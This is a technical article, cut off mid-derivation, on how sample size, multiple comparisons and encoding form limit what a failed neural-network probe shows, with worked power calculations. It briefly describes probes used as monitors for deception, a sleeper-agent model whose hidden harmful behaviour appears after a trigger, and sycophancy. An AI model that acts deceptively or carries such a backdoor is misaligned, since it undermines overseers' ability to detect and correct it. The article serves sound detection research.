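# Null results in neural network probing: statistical power, multiple comparisons and evidence of absence

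## Probes, comparisons and null results

Probing tests what information a neural network holds in its internal states. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and test whether those numbers vary with some property of the input, such as the gender of a person in a sentence or the truth of a statement. If they do, the researchers can make a detection claim, that the network encodes the property. If the test finds no difference and no readable signal, they have a null result. Many then make an absence claim, that the network does not encode the property or encodes it too weakly to matter.

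Showing that a network lacks a property takes more than a null result from a probe. How much more depends on the sample size, the number of tests and the form in which the network might hold the property. This matters in practice because probes, which began as a diagnostic technique, are now also used as safety monitors for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this history. Auditors also use probes to look for social bias. When a probe fails and a developer reports "no sign of deception", the result may reflect the network or only the limits of the test.

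### Hidden states, layers and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector for every token, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. This vector is called the hidden state, or activation, at that layer and position. A model with 32 layers computes 3,200 hidden states for a 100-token prompt.

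In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms what is already at that position. The hidden state after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the 20 layers added to it. Hidden states at neighbouring layers share most of that sum, so a signal at layer 20 will usually appear at layer 21 too.

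A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a property, while the network itself stays frozen. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products and a constant:

score = w · h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a hidden state lies. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the idea to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits their work as an early and influential example of probing. Neuroscientists had already been training classifiers on brain scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment.

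In Belinkov's formal account, a probe's performance depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's training data. This matters for null results because a low score can come from any of these.

### Two common designs

In a comparison, the researcher collects hidden states for inputs with and without the property and checks whether the two groups differ on average. Each hidden state has thousands of numbers, so the researcher usually reduces it to one by projecting it onto a direction, which measures how far along that direction it lies. The direction often comes from separate examples. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between a test and real use, the direction at each layer comes from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in framing.

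Researchers often measure the gap between the groups with Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. At d = 0.35, the groups overlap heavily. *DPN-LE* (2026), a method for finding and editing neurons tied to personality traits, uses Cohen's d to compare samples high and low in a trait at each layer.

The other design is to train a probe, which learns a direction from labelled examples instead of using one the researcher chose. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out examples. Two common measures are accuracy and the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues recorded hidden states from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, while it processed true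 and false statements. Using layer 12, their classifier told the two apart with 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous statements.

A trained probe may fail because it has thousands of weights and too few examples to fit them. A comparison along a fixed direction has nothing to fit, so it can work with less data, but it cannot detect differences at right angles to that direction. With a good direction, it can be very sensitive. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The team built its direction from the contrast between answering yes and answering no to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?". Projection onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99.

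### How researchers read a failed probe

Some early probing papers inferred from a probe's failure that the information was absent. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Opinion has since shifted, and Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, since the probe may not be expressive enough to decode information that is present. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports a consensus, drawn from Belinkov's review, that a negative result is weak evidence of absence and shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

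A linear probe's failure on a small sample does not show that a property is linearly undecodable, because the same probe might succeed with more data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, illustrate this with a hypothetical auditor who tests one model for gender stereotypes on three datasets. Her probe reaches an AUC of 1.0 on matched sentence pairs ("He is a doctor", "She is a doctor") and 0.70 on realistic text, where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute. On a hundred sentences with even sparser demographic markers, it reaches 0.55, which she cannot distinguish from chance. Hai and Li recommend reporting a result like the last as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

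*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, holds that if all attempted probes fail, this is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. This is reasonable only if at least some of those probes would have succeeded had the information been there. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the probability that a probe detects information that is present, known in significance testing as statistical power.

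### The terms of significance testing

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that some effect is zero. In a comparison of hidden states, the null hypothesis is that both groups have the same mean along the chosen direction. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, assuming that the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are true. Researchers choose a threshold beforehand, by convention 0.05, and call a result significant if p is at or below it.

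A false positive is a significant result where there is no effect. A significance threshold of 0.05 limits false positives, in the long run, to 5% of the tests in which the null hypothesis is true. A false negative is a non-significant result where there is an effect. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists, so the false-negative rate for that size is one minus the power. Researchers choose the threshold directly, but power also depends on the sample and the effect size, so they don't know it unless they calculate it.

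A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an effect is zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, imagine two trials that observe the same difference of 3 units. The standard error, which measures the chance variation in the estimate, is 2 in one trial and 1 in the other, so the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. By the 0.05 threshold, only the second trial found an effect, even though both observed the same difference.

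A 95% confidence interval shows this because it contains every effect size that the data would not reject at the 0.05 threshold. The interval runs from about −1 to 7 for the noisier trial and from about 1 to 5 for the other. The noisier trial is compatible with no effect, but it is equally compatible with an effect of 6, which is as far from the observed 3 as zero is.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, applies the same caution to a probe for identifying, from a model's hidden states, which of the options the model had not chosen would have led onward in small rule-based worlds described in text. In the key condition, the probe's accuracy was 0.521, against 0.5 for guessing (p = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that the model holds no representation of paths not taken. Under the principle the paper calls "detection–absence asymmetry", a failed detection is a result about one instrument on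 one set of cases and does not automatically demonstrate absence across the model.

### Absence of evidence

Medical researchers faced the problem of interpreting null results before AI researchers did. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note in the *British Medical Journal*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" because it found no significant difference. They wrote that the word implies the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to produce evidence of one.

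Their example is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, in which a doctor injects the vein to close it. A reported calculation suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100. This gave it a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference that the investigators considered clinically worthwhile existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

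At the 0.05 threshold, a test comes out significant about 5% of the time even when there is no difference. The trial had about the same chance of a significant result if there was a worthwhile difference between the treatments, so its null result could not help anyone decide whether there was one. The more likely a test was to detect an effect, the stronger the evidence its null result gives that the effect is absent, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can mislead. A null result from 1,800 patients would have been considerable evidence against a worthwhile difference.

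Altman and Bland cite a sample of 71 non-significant trials, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Misreading non-significant results as evidence of no effect also did harm. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack reached significance, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Most of the trials used streptokinase, and Altman and Bland attribute the long delay before doctors appreciated its value to the non-significant results.

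*Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) criticizes a trial that declared adenoid surgery ineffective against further ear infections, although its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. The investigators had been looking for a 25% reduction. People make the same mistake outside medicine. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistics. In work with Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals.

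### A null result across 32 layers

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model encodes some property of its prompts. The team writes 50 prompts with the property and 50 without, and records one hidden state per prompt at each of 32 layers. It has already chosen one direction without using these prompts. At each layer, the team projects the hidden states onto that direction, which gives 50 numbers per group, and computes a Cohen's d and a p-value from them.

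The largest d at any layer is 0.35, with a p-value of about 0.08. Each of the 32 tests could produce a false positive, so the team applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. No layer meets the corrected threshold, and the team writes, "The model does not encode the property."

The team is fictional, but it has not been careless. It kept its test data out of the choice of direction, and its correction is a standard one. The trouble is in the final sentence, which treats one explanation as settled when at least four are open, and more than one of them may be true:

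- Nothing is there. The model does not encode the property at any of these layers, and 0.35 is simply the largest of 32 chance fluctuations.
- There were too few data. The property does shift the hidden states, by a modest amount that 50 prompts a side could not distinguish from noise. Whether that is plausible depends on the power of the comparison, which the team never calculated.
- The threshold was too strict. The Bonferroni correction buys protection against false positives with a higher risk of false negatives, and neighbouring layers hold so much in common that 32 may overstate the number of separate tests. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a p-value of 0.08 misses the uncorrected 0.05 as well.
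- The test looked for the wrong form of encoding. The property may lie along another direction, at token positions the team did not record, or in a pattern that no single direction captures. Extra prompts would not help with that, however many the team wrote.

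## Effect size and power when two groups of activations are compared

The fictional team used 50 prompts per group, and the largest effect it found was d = 0.35. Whether 50 prompts were too few depends on how big a difference the team wanted to find and how precisely 50 prompts can measure it. Cohen's d expresses both on the same scale. For simplicity, suppose at first that the team tested only the layer where d was 0.35.

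### Cohen's d, AUC and accuracy

Let m₁ and m₀ be the means of the projected values in the two groups, s₁ and s₀ their standard deviations and n₁ and n₀ the group sizes. In full, Cohen's d is

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²) / (n₁ + n₀ − 2) ]

The denominator s is the pooled standard deviation. It measures the spread within the groups and ignores the gap between them.

Another sample of prompts would give a different d. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their own internal representations, applies d to a probe's output and gives its standard error as

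SE = √[ (n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀)) ]

With n prompts in each group, the standard error of Cohen's d is approximately √(2/n + d²/(4n)). The second term is tiny unless d is large, so for modest effects SE ≈ √(2/n). With 50 prompts per group, this simpler formula gives 0.200. The full formula gives 0.202 at d = 0.35 and 0.245 at d = 2, so the simpler one is too low for large effects.

If the projected values in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, d also determines the AUC and the accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a random value from the group with the higher mean exceeds a random value from the other group. The difference between two such values has a mean of d standard deviations and, because variances add, a standard deviation √2 times that of a single value. The AUC is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that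 lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. If the groups are equally common, the best threshold lies halfway between the means, d/2 standard deviations from each, and gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2).

| Cohen's d | AUC, Φ(d/√2) | Best accuracy, Φ(d/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.528 | 0.520 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.540 |
| 0.35 | 0.598 | 0.569 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.599 |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.655 |
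| 2 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.977 |

The conversions can mislead when the normal assumption fails. Suppose a property leaves 95% of the positive prompts unchanged and shifts the other 5% by six standard deviations. Then d is only about 0.22 and the AUC about 0.525, but a high threshold would pick out that 5% with almost no false alarms. A safety monitor might need such a signal, which would be easy to miss from d or the AUC.

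### Why "small", "medium" and "large" do not carry over

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a Cohen's d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He offered these labels as conventions for behavioural research, to use when nothing better was available. AI papers often adopt them unchanged. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) lists them as interpretation guidelines. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a study of models that answer wrongly despite knowing the answer, adds "very large" for anything above 1.5.

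Cohen's effect-size labels do more damage when they decide how a result is classified. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They took features that seemed to respond to reasoning, inserted the words that most activated each one into text that contained no reasoning, and measured the rise in activation with Cohen's d. A feature with d of at least 0.8 and p below 0.01 counted as driven by individual words. A feature with d below 0.2 *or* p of at least 0.05 counted as "context-dependent", with a negligible effect.

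Ma and colleagues' classification counts a feature's effect as negligible if it is small or not statistically significant, so a null result can be treated as a small effect. With 15 texts per group, a feature with d = 0.6 would have a p-value of about 0.1 and be classified as negligible. They then tried to break the context-dependent features with counterexamples written by a language model, so a misclassified feature still faced another test. A study that stopped at the classification would lack that second test.

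A Cohen's d of 0.2 or 0.8 has no fixed meaning for activations. In psychology, the standard deviation in the denominator usually reflects natural variation among people. A network computes the same hidden state each time it reads the same prompt, apart from rounding error, so the spread comes entirely from differences in topic, length and wording among the prompts the researcher chose. The same shift in mean activation can give a large d with 50 prompts from one template, which vary little along the direction being measured, and a small d with 50 prompts from real conversations.

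*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports an extreme effect size, though for accuracy scores rather than activations. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 0.525 to 0.866. That gain is large, but d reached 10.98 because the scores without examples barely varied. Dividing the gain by d gives a pooled standard deviation of about 0.03. If the standard deviation had been ten times as large, the same gain would have produced a d of about 1.1.

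Cohen's d also depends on the direction onto which the activations are projected. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 500 positive and 500 negative examples of each. It measures separation with d′, which equals Cohen's d when the groups are the same size. Along the line joining the two group means, the positive and negative activations overlapped heavily for some behaviours. Along a direction found by linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for how the activations spread around those means, they separated completely for the behaviours shown as examples. The d′ values from the two directions did not correlate significantly across the 36 behaviours. The complete separation may reflect overfitting, because the study computed the discriminant direction from the same 1,000 activations that it then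 projected onto it. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 dimensions, and when dimensions outnumber examples, a linear rule can usually separate any two groups, even randomly labelled ones.

Published probing results give a better sense of scale than Cohen's labels. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes told emotional from neutral text with an AUC of at least 0.999 in six models, which converts to a d above 4. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) fits a truth axis in four small Qwen models and reports held-out AUCs from 0.700 to 0.829 on the hidden state, or a d of roughly 0.7 to 1.3. Cohen's "large" effect would be among the weaker of these truth signals and far smaller than the difference between emotional and neutral text.

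Statisticians have long advised planning experiments around an effect that matters in its original units. *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (Lenth, 2001) gives an example in which investigators want to detect a 15 mm Hg fall in blood pressure, and past data suggest a standard deviation of 20. Only then do they divide by the standard deviation to get a standardized effect of 0.75. Raw activation units have no practical meaning, so a probing team needs another starting point, such as the AUC below which a monitor would be useless. If the monitor must reach an AUC of 0.70, the matching d is 0.74.

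### How many prompts a comparison needs

Once the team has settled on an effect size, the number of prompts follows from a short derivation. Over repeated samples, the observed d varies around the true d with a standard error of √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold comes out significant when the observed d is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach 80% power, the true d has to lie far enough above that cutoff for 80% of the observed values to clear it. In a normal distribution, 80% of the values exceed a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. So

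d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

and, solving for n,

n per group ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The two numbers in the bracket are the z-values for the significance threshold and the power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. The last column below gives the power of the team's own design.

| True d | Prompts per group for 80% power | Prompts per group for 90% power | Power with 50 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
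| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,102 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 393 | 526 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 129 | 172 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 85 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 33 | 98% |

The number of prompts needed is proportional to 1/d², so halving the effect size quadruples the number of prompts needed. The formula slightly underestimates this number for small samples, because a t-test must also estimate the standard deviation. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to chatbots' communication styles, gives about 64 participants per group for d = 0.5, one more than the table, and 170 to 180 for d = 0.3, where the formula gives 175. The same arithmetic works for comparing two proportions with Cohen's h, a standardized difference whose standard error is also √(2/n). *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 393 per group for h = 0.20 and reports that its own 200 per group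 could detect effects of 0.28 or more.

The table shows that the fictional team's test had about a 70% chance of detecting the property if it shifts the hidden states by half a standard deviation, and a 17% chance if it shifts them by 0.2 standard deviations. These figures assume a single test at the 0.05 threshold, and the team's correction for 32 layers lowers them further.

Power also determines how much we learn from knowing only that a result was non-significant. The test is non-significant 95% of the time if there is no effect and about 30% of the time if d = 0.5, so a null result favours "no effect" over "d = 0.5" by about three to one. If d = 0.2, the test is non-significant 83% of the time, so a null result barely favours "no effect" over "d = 0.2".

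But the team also knows that the observed d was 0.35. That value is closer to 0.5 than to zero, and under the normal approximation it is about 3.5 times as probable if the true d is 0.5 as it is if the true d is zero. The evidence therefore favors 0.5, whereas the non-significant result alone favored zero. Once the data are in, the observed effect and its confidence interval are more informative than the test's significance and power.

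The interval is 0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or about −0.04 to 0.74, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.49 to 0.70. The data at this layer are therefore compatible both with no signal and with a signal as strong as the weakest truth axis in the Qwen models.

The team looked at 32 layers and picked the one with the largest d. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true effect, so the true d at that layer is probably somewhat below 0.35. But the intervals for the other 31 layers are just as wide, about 0.39 on either side of each estimate.

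### The minimum detectable effect

Solving the sample-size formula for effect size gives the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a stated power. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, this minimum detectable effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With 50 prompts per group, the standard error is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.56 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.65. A team that did this calculation before writing its prompts would know that the study was likely to detect only fairly strong signals.

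The rule of 2.8 standard errors works for any roughly normal estimate, so researchers can apply it even when the standard error has no simple formula. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, applied it to a set of null results about language models that grade research proposals. They estimated each standard error by bootstrap, recalculating the result on thousands of random resamples of the data, and multiplied it by 2.8.

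One of Zhang and Yang's results looks much like the fictional team's. In an exploratory comparison, giving two versions of a judge a list of a proposal's defects had seemed to narrow the gap between their scores more than a mismatched list did. Zhang and Yang tried to replicate this with a third family of models on 33 flawed proposals. The estimate was −0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.33 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.59. They call the replication a null in their main text, but in their appendix they say to read it as inconclusive, because the study could not exclude effects big enough to matter. The second reading is correct, since the interval contains 0.21, the effect they were trying to replicate.

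Another of their null results is far more informative. Giving both judge versions identical background facts moved the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.14. With 128 proposals, the sample was only about four times as large, which by simple scaling would have lowered the minimum detectable effect from 0.59 to about 0.30. The variability of the individual differences therefore matters as much as their number.

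A probing team can gain power without writing more prompts by pairing each prompt that has the property with one that differs only in that respect. Analysing the difference within each pair cancels out whatever the two prompts share, so the pairs have to be closely matched for this to work. When the projections of paired prompts have a correlation of r, the standard error falls from √(2/n) to √(2(1 − r)/n). At r = 0.75, 50 pairs give a standard error of 0.1 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.28, the same as 200 unpaired prompts per group.

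*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how the stored memories of language-model systems drift when different models read them, reports a null result along with the smallest effect it could have detected. One processing step changed a drift score by 0.009, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033. With 172 cases, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, three to four times the observed change. The paper concludes that its null result is at least as consistent with an effect too small to detect as with no effect, and that only a much larger sample could distinguish the two.

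The paper also estimates that detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. That estimate is less reliable because it treats 0.009 as the true effect. The present sample would already have been enough for 80% power if the true effect were at the top of the interval, and no sample would be large enough if the true effect were zero.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

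After a null result, researchers often want to know whether their test had enough power. Some statistical packages calculate power by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. For the fictional team, an observed d of 0.35 gives a power of 42%. The team might then write that the study "had only 42% power" and so may have missed a real effect.

The observed power of 42% adds no information beyond the p-value, as *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) demonstrated. The team's d is 1.75 standard errors from zero, and that ratio determines both the p-value of 0.08 and the observed power of 42%. Any other comparison with a p-value of 0.08 would also have an observed power of 42%, whether it used 50 prompts or 50,000. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, 0.20 to 25% and 0.50 to 10%.

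In ordinary tests of this kind, a non-significant result therefore has observed power of at most about 50%. This means researchers cannot argue, as some hope to, that an effect is probably absent because they found nothing despite high observed power. Statistics teachers now routinely warn against using observed power this way, and the University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* briefly explains the problem for students.

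Power calculated from the observed effect still turns up in AI papers. *Agentic Scaffolding* reports "achieved power" above 0.99 for its pooled comparison, which adds no information because the same comparison had a p-value below 0.001. The paper handles a null result well in the same appendix. It calls a correlation of −0.16 across only six models (p = 0.77) inconclusive, and notes that 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.5 would have taken about 29 models.

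Objections to observed power do not apply to every power calculation done after the data are in, because they depend on where the effect size comes from. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues, citing earlier writers, that the labels "post hoc" and "observed" blur different practices together. The team's power figures of 70% for d = 0.5 and 17% for d = 0.2 depend on the sample size and on effects chosen without looking at the 0.35, so they would be the same whether calculated before the experiment or afterward. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Common Misteaks*, power calculated from a finished study may be legitimate for planning the next study, depending on the method, but not for describing the finished one.

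Hoenig and Heisey also objected to reading the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. In the fictional case, the test had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.56 and found no significant difference, but the true effect could still be larger than 0.56, because the team's confidence interval extends to 0.74. The data do not reject a true d of 0.74, even though the test would have had about 96% power to detect it. Treating 0.56 as an upper limit ignores the observed effect, which was not far short of significance.

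If a second team runs the same experiment with 20 prompts per group and also observes d = 0.35, its minimum detectable effect is 0.89, against 0.56 for the original, larger study. By the argument from power, the larger study gives stronger evidence that there is no effect. But its p-value is 0.08 and the smaller study's is 0.27, so the larger study also gives stronger evidence that there is an effect. This contradiction has been called the "power approach paradox".

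The larger study's confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.74, and the smaller study's runs from −0.27 to 0.97. The larger study rules out more big effects and also comes closer to ruling out zero. Power alone shows neither. Hoenig and Heisey therefore recommended interpreting finished experiments with confidence intervals and equivalence tests. An equivalence test requires the researcher to name in advance the largest effect that would be too small to matter.

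Power and the minimum detectable effect are still the right tools for designing a study and for judging a null result published without an interval or an effect size. Many probing papers report only that a comparison was not significant at any layer. If such a paper used 50 prompts per group, a reader can still work out that the test would usually have missed an effect of 0.2.

### Certain but trivial, weak but numerous

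Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even negligible differences become significant. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) uses the internal vectors of AlphaEarth, a model that summarizes satellite data for each 10-metre patch of ground in 64 numbers, to tell farmland from other land in Maine. Its training data contain about 8.6 million labelled pixels, of which about 22.5% are farmland. If those pixels were independent, the standard error of d for any one of the 64 numbers would be about 0.0008, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.0023, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.5006. The paper notes that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the real precision is lower, but almost any difference between farmland and forest would still be significant. The p-value therefore could not be used to judge whether a number helps to identify a field.

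Language-model researchers can easily collect enough data for tiny effects to reach significance, because every token supplies a hidden state and a few thousand documents supply millions of them. A result like "significant at all 32 layers, p < 0.001" is compatible with an effect size of d = 0.02. A claim to have detected a difference would be correct, but a classifier using the tested direction would be right only 50.4% of the time.

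Weak effects can still be important, because many of them can combine into a strong one. Suppose the hidden state contains 100 directions that vary independently, and the property shifts each by d = 0.2. Each direction alone has an AUC of 0.556. If we scale each projection to a standard deviation of 1 and add all 100, the gap between the group means is 100 × 0.2 = 20. The standard deviation of the sum is only √100 = 10, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The sum therefore has d = 20/10 = 2, which gives an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84%.

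With k independent directions of equal strength, the combined separation is d√k. When the strengths differ, the best weighting gives

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²)

A researcher who tests the 100 directions one at a time, with 50 prompts per group, has 17% power for each. About 17 directions would reach p < 0.05, compared with 5 expected by chance, and a correction for 100 tests would typically leave one or none. The researcher might conclude that no individual direction encodes the property, even though a weighted sum of the activations along all 100 predicts it with an AUC of 0.92.

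Independence is a strong assumption. If every pair of the 100 directions has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their fluctuations cancel less well, and the combined separation drops from 2 to 0.6, for an AUC of 0.67. Adding more directions would hardly help, because the separation cannot exceed 0.2/√0.1, or about 0.63. Correlation can also increase the separation. A direction with d = 0 carries no signal by itself, but it becomes useful if its fluctuations closely correlate with those of a direction that does carry signal, because subtracting one from the other removes noise. With a correlation of 0.9, the pair reaches a separation of 0.46, compared with 0.2 for the informative direction alone. The effect sizes of individual units therefore do not determine how well the units separate the groups when combined.

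Experiments on trained networks have found properties that are easy to read from the whole hidden state but hard to find in its parts. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the final 256-number hidden state of PolarBERT, a network that estimates where neutrinos came from using light detected in Antarctic ice. A linear probe on all 256 numbers predicted the network's own error in direction with an AUC of 0.925, equivalent to a d of about 2. No single autoencoder feature passed their validation for that property.

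Their strict validation required a feature to work both on held-out data and after the researchers matched events on nuisance variables such as total brightness, so features that failed may still have carried some signal. Another of their results suggests that many did. As the share of low-quality detector signals rose, average activation fell steadily for 194 features and rose steadily for another 135, but only a few features were sharp enough to validate individually. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe a continuous axis of event quality spread over many features, and warn that a concept missing from one dictionary may still be present in the model.

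Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seems to behave similarly in Gemma 2. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe trained on raw hidden states was more accurate than one trained on sparse-autoencoder features, although the raw probe's weights clustered near zero with no large outliers. Small weights are weaker evidence of a spread-out signal than they may seem, because common training methods penalize large weights and a dimension whose values vary widely needs only a small weight to affect the prediction. Still, the raw probe did not rely mainly on a few dimensions.

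A few units together can separate two groups of activations that single units separate poorly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Gurnee and colleagues, who limited probes to a few neurons at a time. Individual neurons that responded to one compound word also responded to unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons' activations separated the compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data.

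Measuring the separation of whole hidden states avoids depending on single units. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared distance between the two group means across all dimensions by the total variance of both groups. If all k dimensions have the same independent noise, this ratio equals D²/2k. It is 0.02 for the 100 weak directions, and would be the same if one direction had d = 2 and the other 99 carried no signal. A search through single units would probably miss the signal in the first case but find it immediately in the second.

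Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the researchers could steer a model's behaviour towards a trait by adding a vector to its hidden states. Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that this is only a correlation and that they tested only multiple-choice questions. But it suggests that the joint separation reflects something about how a network works, and is more than an artefact of adding up many small numbers.

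The fictional team would do far better to test the combined score than any single direction. At a separation of 2, a comparison with 50 prompts per group would almost always be significant. To compute the score, though, the team would have to know how to weight the 100 directions. A trained probe can learn the weights, but each one reflects an effect too weak to distinguish reliably from zero with 50 prompts per group.

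## How much data a probe needs before its failure means anything

The fictional team could train a probe on its 100 prompts to learn the weights it lacks. It would then need training examples to set the direction and held-out examples, which the probe has not seen, to measure how well that direction separates the groups. Too few of either can produce a null result.

### The noise in a held-out AUC

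Suppose a probe has learned nothing useful, so its scores on n₊ positive and n₋ negative test items have no connection with the labels. Every ordering of positives and negatives is then equally likely. Over these orderings the AUC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √[ (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋) ]

The AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so the formula holds for any network and any distribution of scores without ties. With one positive and one negative item, the AUC is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5, as the formula gives. For n items split evenly between the classes, σ₀ is close to 1/√(3n).

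A probe that has learned something should score above chance, so the usual test is one-sided. At the 0.05 level, an AUC is significant if it is more than 1.645σ₀ above 0.5. For 80% power, the true AUC has to be about 0.84σ₀ above that cutoff.

| Balanced test items | σ₀ | Smallest significant AUC | True AUC needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.082 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.595 | 0.64 |
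| 300 | 0.033 | 0.555 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.530 | 0.545 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.509 | 0.514 |

If the team trains on 50 of its 100 prompts and tests on the other 50, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a probe with a true AUC of 0.70, the value for the weakest truth axis in the Qwen models. A weaker signal would often produce a null result.

The number of items in the rarer class limits the precision. With 10 positive and 990 negative items, σ₀ is 0.092, about the same as with 20 items of each class, and 80% power requires a true AUC of about 0.73. Adding more negatives would hardly help, because σ₀ cannot fall below 0.091 with 10 positives. This matters for behaviours like deception, where a researcher may have thousands of ordinary transcripts and a handful of confirmed cases.

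The formula applies to a probe scored on one test set and trained on other data. Scores pooled over cross-validation folds vary more, so Hai and Li multiply σ₀ by 1.4.

### The cost of learning a direction

The figures above take the probe's true AUC as given, but that AUC also depends on the training set. The simplest trained probe uses the difference between the two group means as its weights. If the hidden state has k independent dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, each weight equals the true difference plus noise with variance 2/m, where m is the number of training examples per class. When the best possible direction would separate the groups by D, the learned direction separates new examples by roughly

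D² / √(D² + 2k/m)

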